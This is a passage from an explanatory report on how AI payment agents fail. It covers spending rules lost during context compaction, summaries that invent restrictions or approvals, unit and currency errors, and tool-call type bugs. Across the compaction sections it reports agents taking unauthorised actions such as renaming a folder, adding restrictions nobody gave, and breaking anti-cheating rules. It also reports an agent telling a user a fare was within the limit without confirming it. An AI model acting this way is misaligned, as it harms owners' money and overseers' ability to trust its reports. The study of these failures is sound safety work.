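Adding the instruction after the summary worked almost perfectly, but this test measured only the next response. In the inbox experiment, the agent continued for many steps after the reminder, which may explain some of the 13 failures. A harness could reduce this risk by repeating the spending rule just before each payment, as well as after compaction.

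Wang and colleagues used a small model to identify the rules. It read each user message and added any standing instruction to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list captured about 93% of all instructions but only 88% of those that governed actions. That is a poor result for spending limits, so it would be safer for the owner to enter a limit in a settings field.

### Why prohibitions disappear first

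In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary still contained them. The summaries kept 81%, far more than in CONPACT.

Summaries omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what the agent should build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or change. When a second model judged the same summaries, the measured losses were higher overall but the gap was similar.

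The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can finish a program without remembering that the user told it to leave one file alone. It can also work out many of the requirements from the code it has already written, but the code doesn't show what the user prohibited. In the café, the agent can tell from an order confirmation that the owner wanted beans, but it can't tell from the purchase records that it should have asked first.

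Asking for a better summary may not solve this. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. The first summary still left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule usually could not be recovered.

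The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

These omissions affected behaviour less clearly than Chen's results would suggest. Salle and colleagues compared how often agents broke a rule after a summary had lost it and after a summary had kept it. In the program-rebuilding tests, the rates were 0.6% for lost rules and 0.3% for kept rules. In the real coding sessions, they were 29% (7 of 24) and 19% (26 of 137). Agents broke lost rules more often in both settings, as expected, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

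The effect was weaker partly because a lost rule often didn't matter. Half of the instructions missing from the coding summaries never became relevant again, whereas all of Chen's tests ended with a request that would break the rule. Compaction also didn't cause some of the violations. In 10 of the 12 program-rebuilding runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it broke a rule before the first compaction.

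Instructions on how to work are the closest parallel to "ask before paying". Agents broke 4 of the 7 such instructions that had disappeared and come up again, compared with 3 of the 19 that had survived. The difference is large, but seven cases are too few to be conclusive.

A café agent might similarly lose its $200 rule and go weeks without an order large enough for the rule to apply. The owner would see no problem during that time, and the agent would place the first expensive order without asking.

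### Summaries that add rules or approvals

Compaction can also introduce a rule that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for these errors in synthetic office and coding tasks. Each task had a list of permitted actions and a record of approvals, so Chu could check every claim in a summary against the truth.

On a set of new tasks, Qwen3-8B invented or exaggerated a restriction in 1.2% of its summaries and gpt-oss-20b did so in 2.4%. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

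A typical invented restriction required the agent to request approval before publishing on an internal wiki, although the task allowed it to publish without approval. A payment agent with the same problem might delay paying a $60 electricity bill while waiting for permission the owner had never required. The owner would lose no money at first but could later owe a late fee.

Chu measured the effect of these sentences by restoring each task to the moment of compaction and rerunning the next stage with the sentence replaced by neutral filler. For invented restrictions, the results were weak. In the main planned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the edited one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two later rounds showed somewhat larger drops, but only one passed its planned statistical test.

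False approvals are more dangerous because the agent may act without asking. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. It did not rename the folder in any run where filler replaced the false sentence.

Across two rounds, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and 7 of 120 with the edited ones. Chu decided to combine these rounds only after seeing the data, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 of 48 runs to 11 of 48. The effect is probably real for gpt-oss-20b, which accounted for all the improvement in the first two rounds, but there is little evidence about larger models.

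Pinning the spending rule would not stop an agent from acting on a cancelled approval. Suppose the café owner approves the $380 bean order on Friday morning and cancels the approval that afternoon. If the summary contains only "bean order approved", the agent can still pay with the $200 rule in its context, because the summary omits the cancellation. The harness would also have to store each approval with its amount and recipient, and delete it when the owner withdraws it.

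Adding the correct information beside a false approval may not stop an agent from acting on the approval. When Chu inserted false approvals into otherwise sound summaries, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions reduced this only to 42, while replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to 1.

Clearer instructions prevented many of the invented restrictions. The original system message said vaguely that approval was necessary for some actions. Chu replaced this with a sentence limiting the requirement to cases where the rules or the user had asked for approval. On held-out tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. A spending rule could similarly state that payments over $200 need approval and smaller ones do not.

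### From these experiments to payments

None of these four studies followed a spending rule through compaction to a real payment. They show how such a payment could happen, but they can't show how often it does. The inference needs six premises:

1. The owner's rule is only in the conversation. If it is also in a system message, a pinned store or an instruction file that the harness reloads, it can survive. None of the studies measured where owners of payment agents put their rules.

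2. The session becomes long enough for compaction. An agent that buys data or supplies for weeks will accumulate many receipts and tool results, so this is likely unless the harness starts new sessions. A reset like Lobstar Wilde's can remove a rule in the same way.

3. The summary leaves out the rule. All the studies that measured such losses found them, but the rates differed widely, from 19% of instructions in real coding sessions to 83% in CONPACT. Only Chen's purchase limit concerned money. Wang and colleagues tested emails, chats, tool use and research, and Salle and colleagues tested coding and research.

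4. A payment comes up that the rule would have stopped or delayed. Chen built this into every test. The coding sessions suggest that many lost rules never become relevant, though a spending limit is likely to matter eventually if the agent keeps buying things.

5. The agent makes the payment without the rule. It did so in nine of Chen's 21 simulated purchases. The email deletions show that agents also take unapproved actions during longer tasks, but models might be more careful when they know that real money is involved. Chu's tasks, which covered records, reports and code, do not help to answer this.

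6. Nothing outside the model blocks the payment. If the café's card had a $200 limit on each purchase, the card company would have declined the $380 order whatever the summary contained.

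## Wrong amounts, units and currencies

An agent that has the correct balance and spending rules can still send the wrong amount. Suppose a user asks it to pay 25 USDC, and it passes the number 25 to a tool that takes amounts in millionths of a USDC. The recipient gets 0.000025 USDC, and the tool reports success because 25 is a valid amount in either unit.

Arithmetic shows how such errors arise and how large they can be, but there is little direct evidence of how often agents make them. Errors at two cryptocurrency businesses, Paxos and Moonwell, involved far larger sums, but neither error occurred in a payment by an agent.

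### The conversion rule

Software converts the amount that a person reads into smallest units by multiplying:

integer amount = displayed amount × 10^decimals

In Yin's example, USDC has six decimals, so a balance of 54.331159 USDC becomes 54.331159 × 1,000,000 = 54,331,159. Software divides by the same power of ten to display the amount. If it uses 18 decimals instead of six, it gets about 5.4 × 10^-11 of a token, which most screens would show as zero.

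The result of the multiplication must also be a whole number. A payment of 0.0000005 USDC would be half of the smallest unit. Rounding would change it to either zero or twice the requested amount, so a well-designed tool rejects the request.

### Converting twice, or not at all

The simplest error is to confuse the displayed amount with the number of smallest units. One USDC is a million smallest units, so the correct integer for a payment of 25 USDC is 25,000,000. If a model enters 25 in a tool that takes smallest units, it sends a tiny fraction of a cent. If it enters 25,000,000 in a tool that takes ordinary USDC, the tool tries to send 25 million USDC.

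Paxos, which issues the dollar token PYUSD, meant to create 300 million tokens and created 300 trillion. This may have happened because the amount was converted to smallest units twice. Wharton's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, whose title gives a smaller figure than its text, notes that the amount was wrong by a factor of 10^6 and that PYUSD has six decimals. An employee who thought the form took amounts in smallest units would have entered 3 × 10^14 for 300 million tokens. If the form took amounts in tokens, it would have multiplied that entry by a million, giving 3 × 10^20 smallest units, or 300 trillion tokens.

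This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a reconstruction, and it involves a person filling in a form rather than an AI agent. An agent could make the same mistake with any tool whose description doesn't give the unit. Paxos was also creating the tokens, so no account balance limited the amount. An agent that tried to send 300 trillion dollars from an ordinary wallet would get an error message.

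### The wrong number of decimals

Software that converts an amount into a token's smallest unit exactly once can still multiply by the wrong power of ten. The dollar token USDT has six decimals on Ethereum, but the version on BNB Chain, another public ledger, has 18. A payment of 50 USDT is therefore 50,000,000 of the smallest units on Ethereum and 50,000,000,000,000,000,000 on BNB Chain.

If an agent copies the Ethereum integer into a BNB Chain payment, it sends 5 × 10^-11 USDT. If it copies the BNB Chain integer into an Ethereum payment, it tries to send 50 trillion USDT and the ledger rejects the transfer.

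A smaller gap between the assumed and actual number of decimals is more dangerous, because the wallet may hold enough to cover the wrong amount. For example, an agent might assume eight decimals, which is correct for the most common bitcoin token on Ethereum, when paying with a token that has six. It would convert 50 tokens into 5,000,000,000 smallest units, which the ledger would treat as 5,000 tokens. If the wallet held 6,000 tokens, the payment would go through at a hundred times the intended amount. Under the decimal-point theory, Lobstar Wilde made a similar error, by a factor of a thousand.

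A token's name is not enough to identify it. "USDT" refers to several tokens on different ledgers, so the agent has to know which ledger it is using and which token contract (the program that keeps that token's balances).

### Currencies without cents

Ordinary currencies have the same problem. Many card-payment services take dollar amounts in cents, so $50 is sent as 5,000. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so the same services take ¥5,000 as 5,000.

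An agent that has been paying American suppliers has a context that contains many amounts multiplied by 100. If it follows that pattern for a Japanese supplier's ¥5,000 bill, it pays ¥500,000. At 150 yen to the dollar, it pays about $3,333 for a bill of about $33.

An agent that multiplies every amount by 100 will overpay in yen and underpay in currencies with more than two decimals. The Kuwaiti dinar, for example, is divided into 1,000 fils, so a service that counts in fils expects five dinars to be entered as 5,000. The agent enters 500, and the supplier receives half a dinar.

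### Digits lost in floating-point numbers

Computers often store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which JavaScript uses for its ordinary numbers. The format holds 53 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (9,007,199,254,740,992) but skips some above that.

An amount in USDC would have to exceed nine billion dollars to reach this limit. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger, has 18 decimals, so 2^53 wei is only about 0.009 ether, or about $18 at $2,000 per ether.

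For example, 1.234567890123456789 ether is 1,234,567,890,123,456,789 wei. The closest number in the floating-point format is 1,234,567,890,123,456,768, which is 21 wei less. That difference is worth far less than a cent, and even for much larger payments the rounding changes the amount by at most about one part in nine quadrillion.

Even a difference this small can make a payment fail. Suppose a wallet holds 1,234,567,890,123,456,700 of a token's smallest units and the user asks the agent to send everything. Converting this amount to floating point rounds it up by 68, so the wallet is 68 units short and the ledger rejects the transfer. The agent gets an insufficient-funds error, although the wallet appears to hold exactly the requested amount.

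Converting dollars to cents with floating-point numbers can also lose a whole cent. Floating-point numbers cannot represent 19.99 exactly, and 19.99 × 100 comes out slightly below 1,999. A program that drops the fraction instead of rounding will charge $19.98. Although the error is small, a supplier's accounting software may leave the invoice marked as unpaid.

### Four SOL, four dollars or four tokens

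An agent can calculate an amount correctly and still pay the wrong sum if the tool sends it in another currency. The stranger who wrote to Lobstar Wilde asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320 at the time. Given the number 4, a tool that sends dollars would send $4, or 0.05 SOL. A tool that sends LOBSTAR would send four tokens, worth about two cents if the agent's whole holding was worth $250,000. At that price, 4 SOL would have been worth about 67,000 LOBSTAR.

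The last of these amounts depends on when the agent looks up the price. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, values the same 4 SOL at $350 instead of $320. An agent needs an exchange rate to fill a request for $320 in SOL, but not a request for 4 SOL. When it converts between dollars and SOL, it should record the rate and the time so that its owner can later tell a price change from a mistake.

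The dollar sign is ambiguous too. A Canadian supplier may write "$100" and mean Canadian dollars. If one US dollar buys 1.40 Canadian dollars, an agent that sends US$100 overpays by 40%. US$100 is a plausible price for many goods, so an owner who skims the account history would probably not notice the error.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes a method for training agents to notice and correct their own mistakes. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 RMB, the Chinese currency, but the budget tool takes US dollars. The agent mentions this in its written reasoning and plans to convert the amount before setting the limit, yet it still puts the wrong currency in the tool call.

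The agent sends two tool calls in the same step. One converts the amount to dollars and returns $2,857.14. The other sets the budget to 20,000, which the tool accepts as $20,000, seven times too high. Because the agent wrote the calls together, the second cannot use the result of the first.

The agent noticed in the next step that it had entered the RMB amount, and it changed the limit to $2,857.14. Nothing had been spent, so the correction undid the error completely. If the tool had transferred the money, the correction would have come too late.

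Li and Cai chose this example to show a successful recovery, so it is weak evidence of how often agents recover. In a preliminary test, they had another model look for errors in simulated tasks carried out by Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had not received their training. Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of the steps with errors. The test covered mistakes of every kind, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for currency errors.

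In the same example, the user next asked for a business-class flight costing no more than $2,500. The booking tool had no field for a maximum price, and its reply didn't include the cost. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that it couldn't confirm the price, but it told the user that the cost was "within the allowable range". The $2,857.14 budget didn't guarantee that the fare was within the user's limit, because it would also have covered a fare of $2,700.

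### Moonwell's missing multiplication

In February 2026, a currency error in a price caused losses at Moonwell, a lending service that runs on public ledgers. The error was in software that a person wrote with help from an AI coding model. No AI agent chose or made a payment.

Moonwell's users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens. If the value of a user's collateral becomes too low relative to the loan, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. This is called liquidation, and automated programs compete to do it. Moonwell uses a price feed, called an oracle, to value the collateral.

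One form of collateral was cbETH, a Coinbase token that represents ether earning interest. Each cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so calculating its dollar price takes two numbers:

dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account on a site for anonymous authors, says that an update on 15 February left out the second number, ether's dollar price, so the software used the ratio of 1.12 as a dollar price. The market price was about $2,200, so the reported price was too low by a factor of about 1,964, the implied price of ether in dollars. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* also reports the price of $1.12.

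Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH, worth $2,200, and owed $1,000. After the update, a liquidator could repay about $1.12 of the debt and take the token. The loss arose because the borrower still owed about $999, with no collateral behind the loan and little reason to repay it.

Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH in all, worth about $2.4 million at the market price but only about $1,228 at Moonwell's reported price.

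Some users also exploited the low price by depositing a small amount of collateral and borrowing cbETH, which Moonwell treated as almost worthless. According to Rekt, the unpaid loans totaled $1,779,044.83 across eleven currencies, including $1,033,393 in cbETH.

The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that 181 borrowers also had net losses, which Moonwell put at about $2.68 million. Adding these losses to the unpaid loans could count some money twice, depending on whether Moonwell treated an unpaid loan as money the borrower had kept.

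Moonwell's risk manager stopped almost all new borrowing of cbETH within four minutes. But liquidations continued because changing the price feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

The code change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and some early commentary blamed the model for the error, but the evidence for that is incomplete. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as better handling of negative prices, a fix for repeated deployment, and some tidying. The list does not include the missing multiplication, although Rekt later says that "the AI made the error". The evidence is clearer that Claude, another AI reviewer and the human reviewers all failed to catch it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers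 could have made the same mistake.

One of Claude's changes tested whether a price was greater than zero, and a price of $1.12 passes that test. Comparing the price with another source would have caught the error, as would a rule that stopped the update if cbETH was worth less than, say, $500. Rekt quotes the developer Mikko Ohtamaa, who found that Moonwell had tests but none that checked whether the price was reasonable.

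A payment agent that used the same feed could overpay. If its owner asked it to pay $10 in cbETH, it would divide $10 by the feed's low price of $1.12 and send 8.93 cbETH, worth about $19,600.

### Which errors a balance check catches

Very large errors are less dangerous than they look, because the wallet usually can't cover them. But if a mistake multiplies the intended amount *a* by a factor *k*, the payment still succeeds whenever the wallet holds at least *k* × *a*.

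Yin describes a wallet with 2,087 USDT whose owner wants to swap 200 USDT for bitcoin. The table shows how several errors would affect a 200 USDT payment from that wallet, ignoring fees.

| Error | Amount requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool converts to smallest units twice | 200,000,000 USDT | Rejected |
| The agent assumes two decimals too many | 20,000 USDT | Rejected |
| The model writes an extra zero | 2,000 USDT | Goes through |
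| The agent pays a bill of 1,400 RMB as 1,400 USDT | 1,400 USDT | Goes through |
| The agent doesn't convert to smallest units | 0.0002 USDT | Goes through |

The wallet blocks payments that are wrong by a factor of a hundred or a million, but allows those that are wrong by a factor of seven or ten. A larger wallet would allow more of these errors, so an owner who deposits extra money to keep an agent from running out also raises the largest mistaken payment it can make.

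Underpayments always pass this check if the wallet could have covered the correct amount. They are also easy to miss, because the tool confirms them like any other payment. If the wallet displays only two decimal places, its balance may not appear to change.

The recipient is often the first to notice an underpayment. Some sellers' software checks the amount before delivering anything, but a landlord or supplier may just send a reminder a month later. By then the agent has a record of a successful payment, and it may dispute the bill instead of checking whether it paid only a millionth of what it owed.

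Comparing the balance before and after the payment can expose the shortfall, but only if the software gets the decimals independently of the payment tool.

Unit errors can also break spending limits. Suppose an owner wants a limit of $200, and the harness stores it in cents as 20,000. If the payment tool compares that number with an amount in dollars, it will allow payments of up to $20,000.

### Remedies

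No single change to a payment tool prevents all five errors. The table gives the main remedy for each and shows whether a preview in the owner's currency would reveal the error.

| Error | Main remedy | Visible in a preview? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed amount confused with smallest unit | Typed money value, or the unit in the field name | Yes, if the preview shows enough digits |
| Wrong decimals for a token | Decimals read from the token itself | Yes, if the preview uses the correct decimals |
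| Currency without cents | Typed money value | Yes |
| Wrong denomination | Typed money value, if the model names the right currency | Usually |
| Lost precision | Amounts as strings, with exact arithmetic | Rarely |

A tool that accepts the string "1234567890123456789" can convert it directly into an exact integer, preserving every digit as long as no program along the way converts the string into a floating-point number. The string "25" is still as ambiguous about units as the number 25.

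Putting the unit in the field name is an easy way to reduce that ambiguity. A field called "amount_usdc_smallest_unit" is harder to misread than one called "amount". In Li and Cai's example, the field was called "budget_limit", with no currency. A clearer name might have helped, but the agent entered 20,000 even after noting that the tool required dollars. A field name also can't correct a wrong assumption about decimals, and "amount_cents" is misleading for yen.

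A typed money value keeps the amount and the currency together, for example "20000" with "CNY", the standard code for the Chinese yuan. Software can then reject 20,000 CNY when a tool requires dollars, or convert it at a stated rate. It can also look up how many decimal places each currency has, so the model doesn't have to supply that number, which is zero for the yen and three for the Kuwaiti dinar. For a crypto token, the value should include the ledger and the contract address, since several tokens may share a name.

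The same approach works for prices. If Moonwell's software had labelled 1.12 as ether per cbETH and required dollars per cbETH, the mismatch would have stopped the update before anyone had to judge whether $1.12 was a sensible price. But software can't detect the error if a developer has labelled the ratio as a dollar price.

Most tokens publish their number of decimals on the ledger, where software can read it before each payment. The software should check the ledger that the payment will use, because USDT has a different number of decimals on Ethereum than on BNB Chain. This lookup gives the correct power of ten, but it doesn't show whether the model has already multiplied the amount by it.

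A preview in a familiar currency helps because people can judge $5,000 more easily than 5,000,000,000 smallest units. The software should calculate the displayed value from the integer it is about to sign. If it repeats the model's "50 USDT" instead, the preview will look right even when the payment is wrong. The preview also needs a reliable exchange rate. With Moonwell's feed, it would have shown a cbETH payment at about a two-thousandth of its value. The software should not round small amounts to "$0.00", so that this figure can serve as a warning.

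These remedies work best when software does all the conversion, so that the model never has to write or count zeros. Suppose a user asks an agent to send 50 USDT on BNB Chain. The model writes the string "50", the ledger's name and the token's contract address. The software reads from the contract that the token uses 18 decimals, calculates the 20-digit integer with exact arithmetic, and converts it back for the preview.

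The model can still choose the wrong amount or currency. If the user asks for 4 SOL and the model writes "4" and "USD", the software will correctly convert four dollars and pay the wrong amount. A person has a chance to notice the error if the software shows the original request beside the converted amount. If no one is reviewing payments, the software can compare the two automatically when the request names both an amount and a currency, but a request like "send him a few dollars" has no exact amount to check.

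## Parsing and type errors between agent and payment tool

A model writes its tool calls as text, and other software turns that text into numbers, flags and addresses. A payment can go wrong at this step even when the model has chosen the right amount in the right unit. In Yin's wallet service, the tool could treat an agent's request to preview a payment as permission to pay.

Payment tools usually publish a schema that lists each argument they accept and its type. For example, a tool might take an amount and a recipient as text, and a `confirm` flag as a boolean (true or false). Many agents receive these schemas and call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

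### Malformed calls, misread values and misdescribed tools

A tool call is malformed if it breaks the schema. The agent failures classified in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) include missing arguments, arguments of the wrong type, unknown actions and calls to tools that don't exist. Software can detect a missing recipient without any other information about the payment.

A tool can misread a value that fits its schema. Suppose a program writes 10,000 cents in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation common in ledger software, but drops the "0x" prefix that identifies it, leaving "2710". A tool that reads this as decimal pays $27.10 instead of $100. Conversely, a tool that reads the decimal number "10000" as hexadecimal pays $655.36.

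Amounts stored as text can also be added incorrectly. In JavaScript, adding a fee of 5 to the text "20" joins the two instead of summing them and gives "205", which is still a valid amount.

A misdescribed tool behaves differently from its documentation, even when the call is correct. For example, an exchange's documentation might say that a call replaces an order in one step when it only cancels the order. Checking the arguments can't catch this error because the arguments are valid.

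A tool that doesn't check types can also misread a malformed value, which is how the confirmation flag failed in Yin's service.

### How "false" became permission to pay

Yin's payment tools work in two phases. A call with `confirm` set to false returns a preview with the amount, fees and destination. A second call for the same payment, with `confirm` set to true, releases the signing key.

Some client programs turned `false` into the text "false" before sending it through MCP. In a condition, Python treats any text as true unless it is empty, so the tool skipped the preview. A simplified version looks like this:

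```python
def pay(payment, confirm):
    if not confirm:
        return preview(payment)
    return sign_and_send(payment)

pay(payment, False)      # returns a preview
pay(payment, "false")    # sends the money
```

The text "no" or "0" would also send the money. Yin repaired every tool that moves money by making it interpret text explicitly, with a function named `is_true`. One way to write it is:

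```python
def is_true(value):
    if value is True or value == "true":
        return True
    if value is False or value == "false":
        return False
    raise ValueError("confirm must be true or false")

def pay(payment, confirm):
    if not is_true(confirm):
        return preview(payment)
    return sign_and_send(payment)
```

Anything unexpected, such as "null", now stops the call with an error message that a developer can investigate.

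Yin recorded at least one bypass of this kind but reported no loss from it. If the user would have approved the preview anyway, the payment only goes out a step early. The bypass costs money when the user would have caught another mistake in the preview, such as an extra zero.

The effect of the error depends on how the flag is named. If Yin's tools had used a flag named `preview_only`, the text "false" would still have counted as true, and the tools would have kept showing previews and never paid.

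Other software has similar faults. *Metaobject query returning string for boolean field with "false" value*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, reports that the company's interface returned true as a boolean but false as a string, which Shopify's staff called a bug. A developer who had tested only the true value would have missed it. *MCP tool object parameters are sent as strings; Notion create-pages fails*, a forum thread about the coding program Cursor, describes a related fault that a reply calls a known issue. An earlier case had appeared only when Cursor chose the model automatically, so the same program can send one tool different types.

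A client can also damage the schema before the model sees it. According to the bug report *MCP tool input schemas are stripped of type/enum/default*, the chat program BoltAI removed types and lists of permitted values from some tool descriptions. Those descriptions no longer specified whether a field needed text, a number or a boolean. These are individual reports, so they show that such faults occur but not how often.

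### When the tool rejects the value

Jin and colleagues describe a type error with a safer outcome in GOAT, a toolkit that connects agents to public ledgers. Its plugin for the token exchange Uniswap prepared an approval, a transaction that lets another program take tokens from a wallet. The plugin passed the transaction's value as a hexadecimal string, but the wallet function required a bigint, JavaScript's type for whole numbers of any size. The transaction therefore could not be submitted, and the developers later corrected the type.

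viem's *Getting Started with zkSync*, the documentation of a library for sending such transactions, writes one ether as `1000000000000000000n`, where the *n* marks a bigint. Uniswap's *Create send calldata*, which documents a different request from the one in the GOAT report, returns the value as text. Some program then has to convert it before the wallet can use it.

In *Agent Tool Calling Chaos when MCP Server Tools have Optional or Nullable*, the payments company Skyfire describes a series of rejected calls to a tool that takes money from a wallet and creates a payment token. At first the tool required an identifier in a fixed format, which agents built with the AutoGen framework couldn't produce reliably. Skyfire made the field optional, but agents that used OpenAI's feature for enforcing schemas then failed because it didn't support optional fields.

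Skyfire next made the field nullable, so the agent had to include it but could set it to the empty value null. It also added a nullable expiry time and list of permissions. Agents running Anthropic's models sent the text "null" instead of the empty value. The text was invalid for the expiry time, which had to be a number, and for the permissions, which had to be a list.

The identifier was an ordinary text field by then, so "null" would have been valid there. The same mistake could therefore stop one call and leave a meaningless label on another. Skyfire eventually removed all three fields and kept only the amount and the seller. This made the tool easier to call, but agents could no longer use it to set an expiry time.

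### Do rejected errors cost only service?

The "false" bypass and the GOAT failure suggest that errors lose money when they go unnoticed and disrupt service when they are rejected. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) offers some support from an experiment without payments. Seven models used simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. After a model wrote its first tool call, software replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester instead of London. Each run was paired with a run on the same task without the change.

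Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call passed the tools' checks, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The second comparison is less reliable because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the change.

For GPT-4o-mini, the change added only 2.9 percentage points. Most of its altered runs either executed no call or included one that failed the tools' checks, so the wrong value rarely had an effect. The model was still unreliable, getting 66.9% of the unaltered tasks wrong.

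The agents rarely noticed the substitution. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. A panel of three language models that compared each answer with a description of its task measured an increase of only 2.5 points. An owner who reads an agent's reports without checking the payment record could miss silent errors in the same way.

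Gurram's models are old, and the harness didn't show them the tools' schemas, so current agents may do better. The result still closely matches Yin's case, because in both the value changed after the model wrote it.

Errors that lead to a rejection can still cost money. Lobstar Wilde crashed after an over-long tool name was rejected, and the reset that followed led to the loss of about $40,000 in tokens. If an agent is adding collateral to a loan, a type error could also delay it long enough for someone to liquidate the loan.

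Sellers can lose money when buyers' payments fail. Jin and colleagues found a report that Bindu, a framework for agents that sell services, could finish a task and store the output even after an x402 payment had failed to settle. In another project, a paid task could run after the payment had been verified but without any settlement. Bindu's developers changed the framework to settle the payment before starting the task. This protects the seller, but the buyer may need a refund if the task fails.

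Automatic repair can turn an error that was caught into one that goes unnoticed. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a check that blocks calls with missing fields, wrong types or values outside a permitted list. It sends blocked calls to a repair step, which may ask a model to rewrite the arguments, and then checks them again. Suppose a tool takes amounts in whole cents and rejects "12.50". The model could correctly change it to 1250, but it could also change it to 12 or 13, which would pass the second check and result in a payment of only 12 or 13 cents.

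Silent errors can be harmless, so the rule is only a rough guide. For example, a meaningless label doesn't change the payment, and a flag stuck on "preview only" stops the payment from being made. A rejection is safe if the tool has changed nothing and no deadline or delivery depends on the payment.

### Tools that do not match their descriptions

A tool may carry out half of a request and reject the other half. Yin used an exchange whose documentation described the command for replacing a standing order as atomic, meaning that either the whole command takes effect or none of it does. In practice, the exchange could cancel the old order and then reject the new one, leaving the user with neither order.

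Suppose a user owns 100 tokens priced at $100 each and has a standing order to sell if the price drops to $90. The agent tries to raise that limit to $95, and the exchange cancels the old order but rejects the new one. If the price then falls to $70, the user still has the tokens, now worth $7,000. The old order would have sold them for roughly $9,000.

Yin's software now checks the exchange's conditions for the new order before sending the command. That works only for conditions the software knows about. An agent could instead place the new order before cancelling the old one, but then both might execute.

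Some fields have misleading names. On one prediction market, the field `takerAmount` had to contain 1 in both buy and sell orders, as a fixed marker rather than a quantity. A model that entered the order quantity there would break the market's rule, and a preview that displayed the field as a quantity would misstate a correct order.

Yin discovered this after building separate tools for two similar marketplaces. One of them used a different exchange contract for each market, so permission to trade in one market did not extend to the others. A developer who reused a single tool for both marketplaces could easily have missed these differences.

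Help text can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues cite a command from the trading service GMGN for listing a wallet's open orders. The help text described ordinary authentication, but the server required a signed request and rejected the command. An agent that followed the help text couldn't see its own orders until the developers changed the command to add a signature.

### What developers report

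Jin and colleagues surveyed problems like these on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults as "issues". They searched for projects that combined agents with blockchains or payments and kept the 117 with at least 50 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. These projects had 2,275 issues updated in roughly the previous year. Removing duplicates, advertisements and irrelevant reports left 882 candidates.

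Two language models then independently assigned the issues to seven categories, and a third resolved differences between their labels. Evidence of at least one category appeared in 377 issues from 75 projects. Seventeen issues had two labels, so the counts below add up to 394.

| Category | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing security controls | 118 | A tool runs any command on the computer without restriction |
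| Documentation gaps | 72 | A typing error in a setup command produces only "Invalid input" |
| Dependency and build failures | 72 | A missing software package prevents startup |
| Monitoring and diagnosis gaps | 68 | No identifier connects a request to its transaction |
| Credential and signing failures | 33 | GMGN's command sends no signature |
| Chain runtime failures | 22 | GOAT sends a hexadecimal string instead of a bigint |
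| Payment settlement failures | 9 | Bindu stores finished work after settlement fails |

The survey has no category for type errors. It lists the GOAT error as a chain runtime failure and GMGN's wrong help text under credentials and signing, so it can't show how common type errors are, even among reported problems.

The count for chain runtime failures is also uncertain. One model found 19 and the other 113, with only 17 in common. They agreed on 784 of the 882 issues, or 88.9%, but mostly because both said no. Given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on about 85.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieve:

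κ = (0.889 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) ≈ 0.229

For payment settlement, the same two models reached a kappa of 0.775, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The models disagreed because one applied the chain runtime category more broadly, including ordinary server errors and program crashes, although the definition required a direct connection to the ledger. The third model assigned five of the 98 disputed cases to the category, bringing the total to 22. In the results of the model that applied it more broadly, chain runtime would have been the largest category, ahead of 103 security issues. The ranking in the table therefore depends partly on how the researchers defined the category.

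Issue counts can't be converted into failure rates because nobody knows how many payments or tool calls the projects handled. One issue may describe a fault that happened once or thousands of times. Many of the security issues are about missing safeguards that may never have caused a loss.

Silent errors are also less likely to appear in such a survey. A rejected call produces an error message that a user can paste into a report, but a silent error can't be reported until someone notices it. Finding only nine settlement issues is therefore weak evidence that settlement failures are rare.

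The researchers also checked how projects responded. They found a technical fix, useful guidance or another substantive response for 52 of the 72 dependency and build issues, but for only 7 of the 22 chain runtime issues and 1 of the 9 settlement issues. The last two groups are small, and some fixes may not have been linked to the original report.

### Strict schemas, explicit parsing and contract tests

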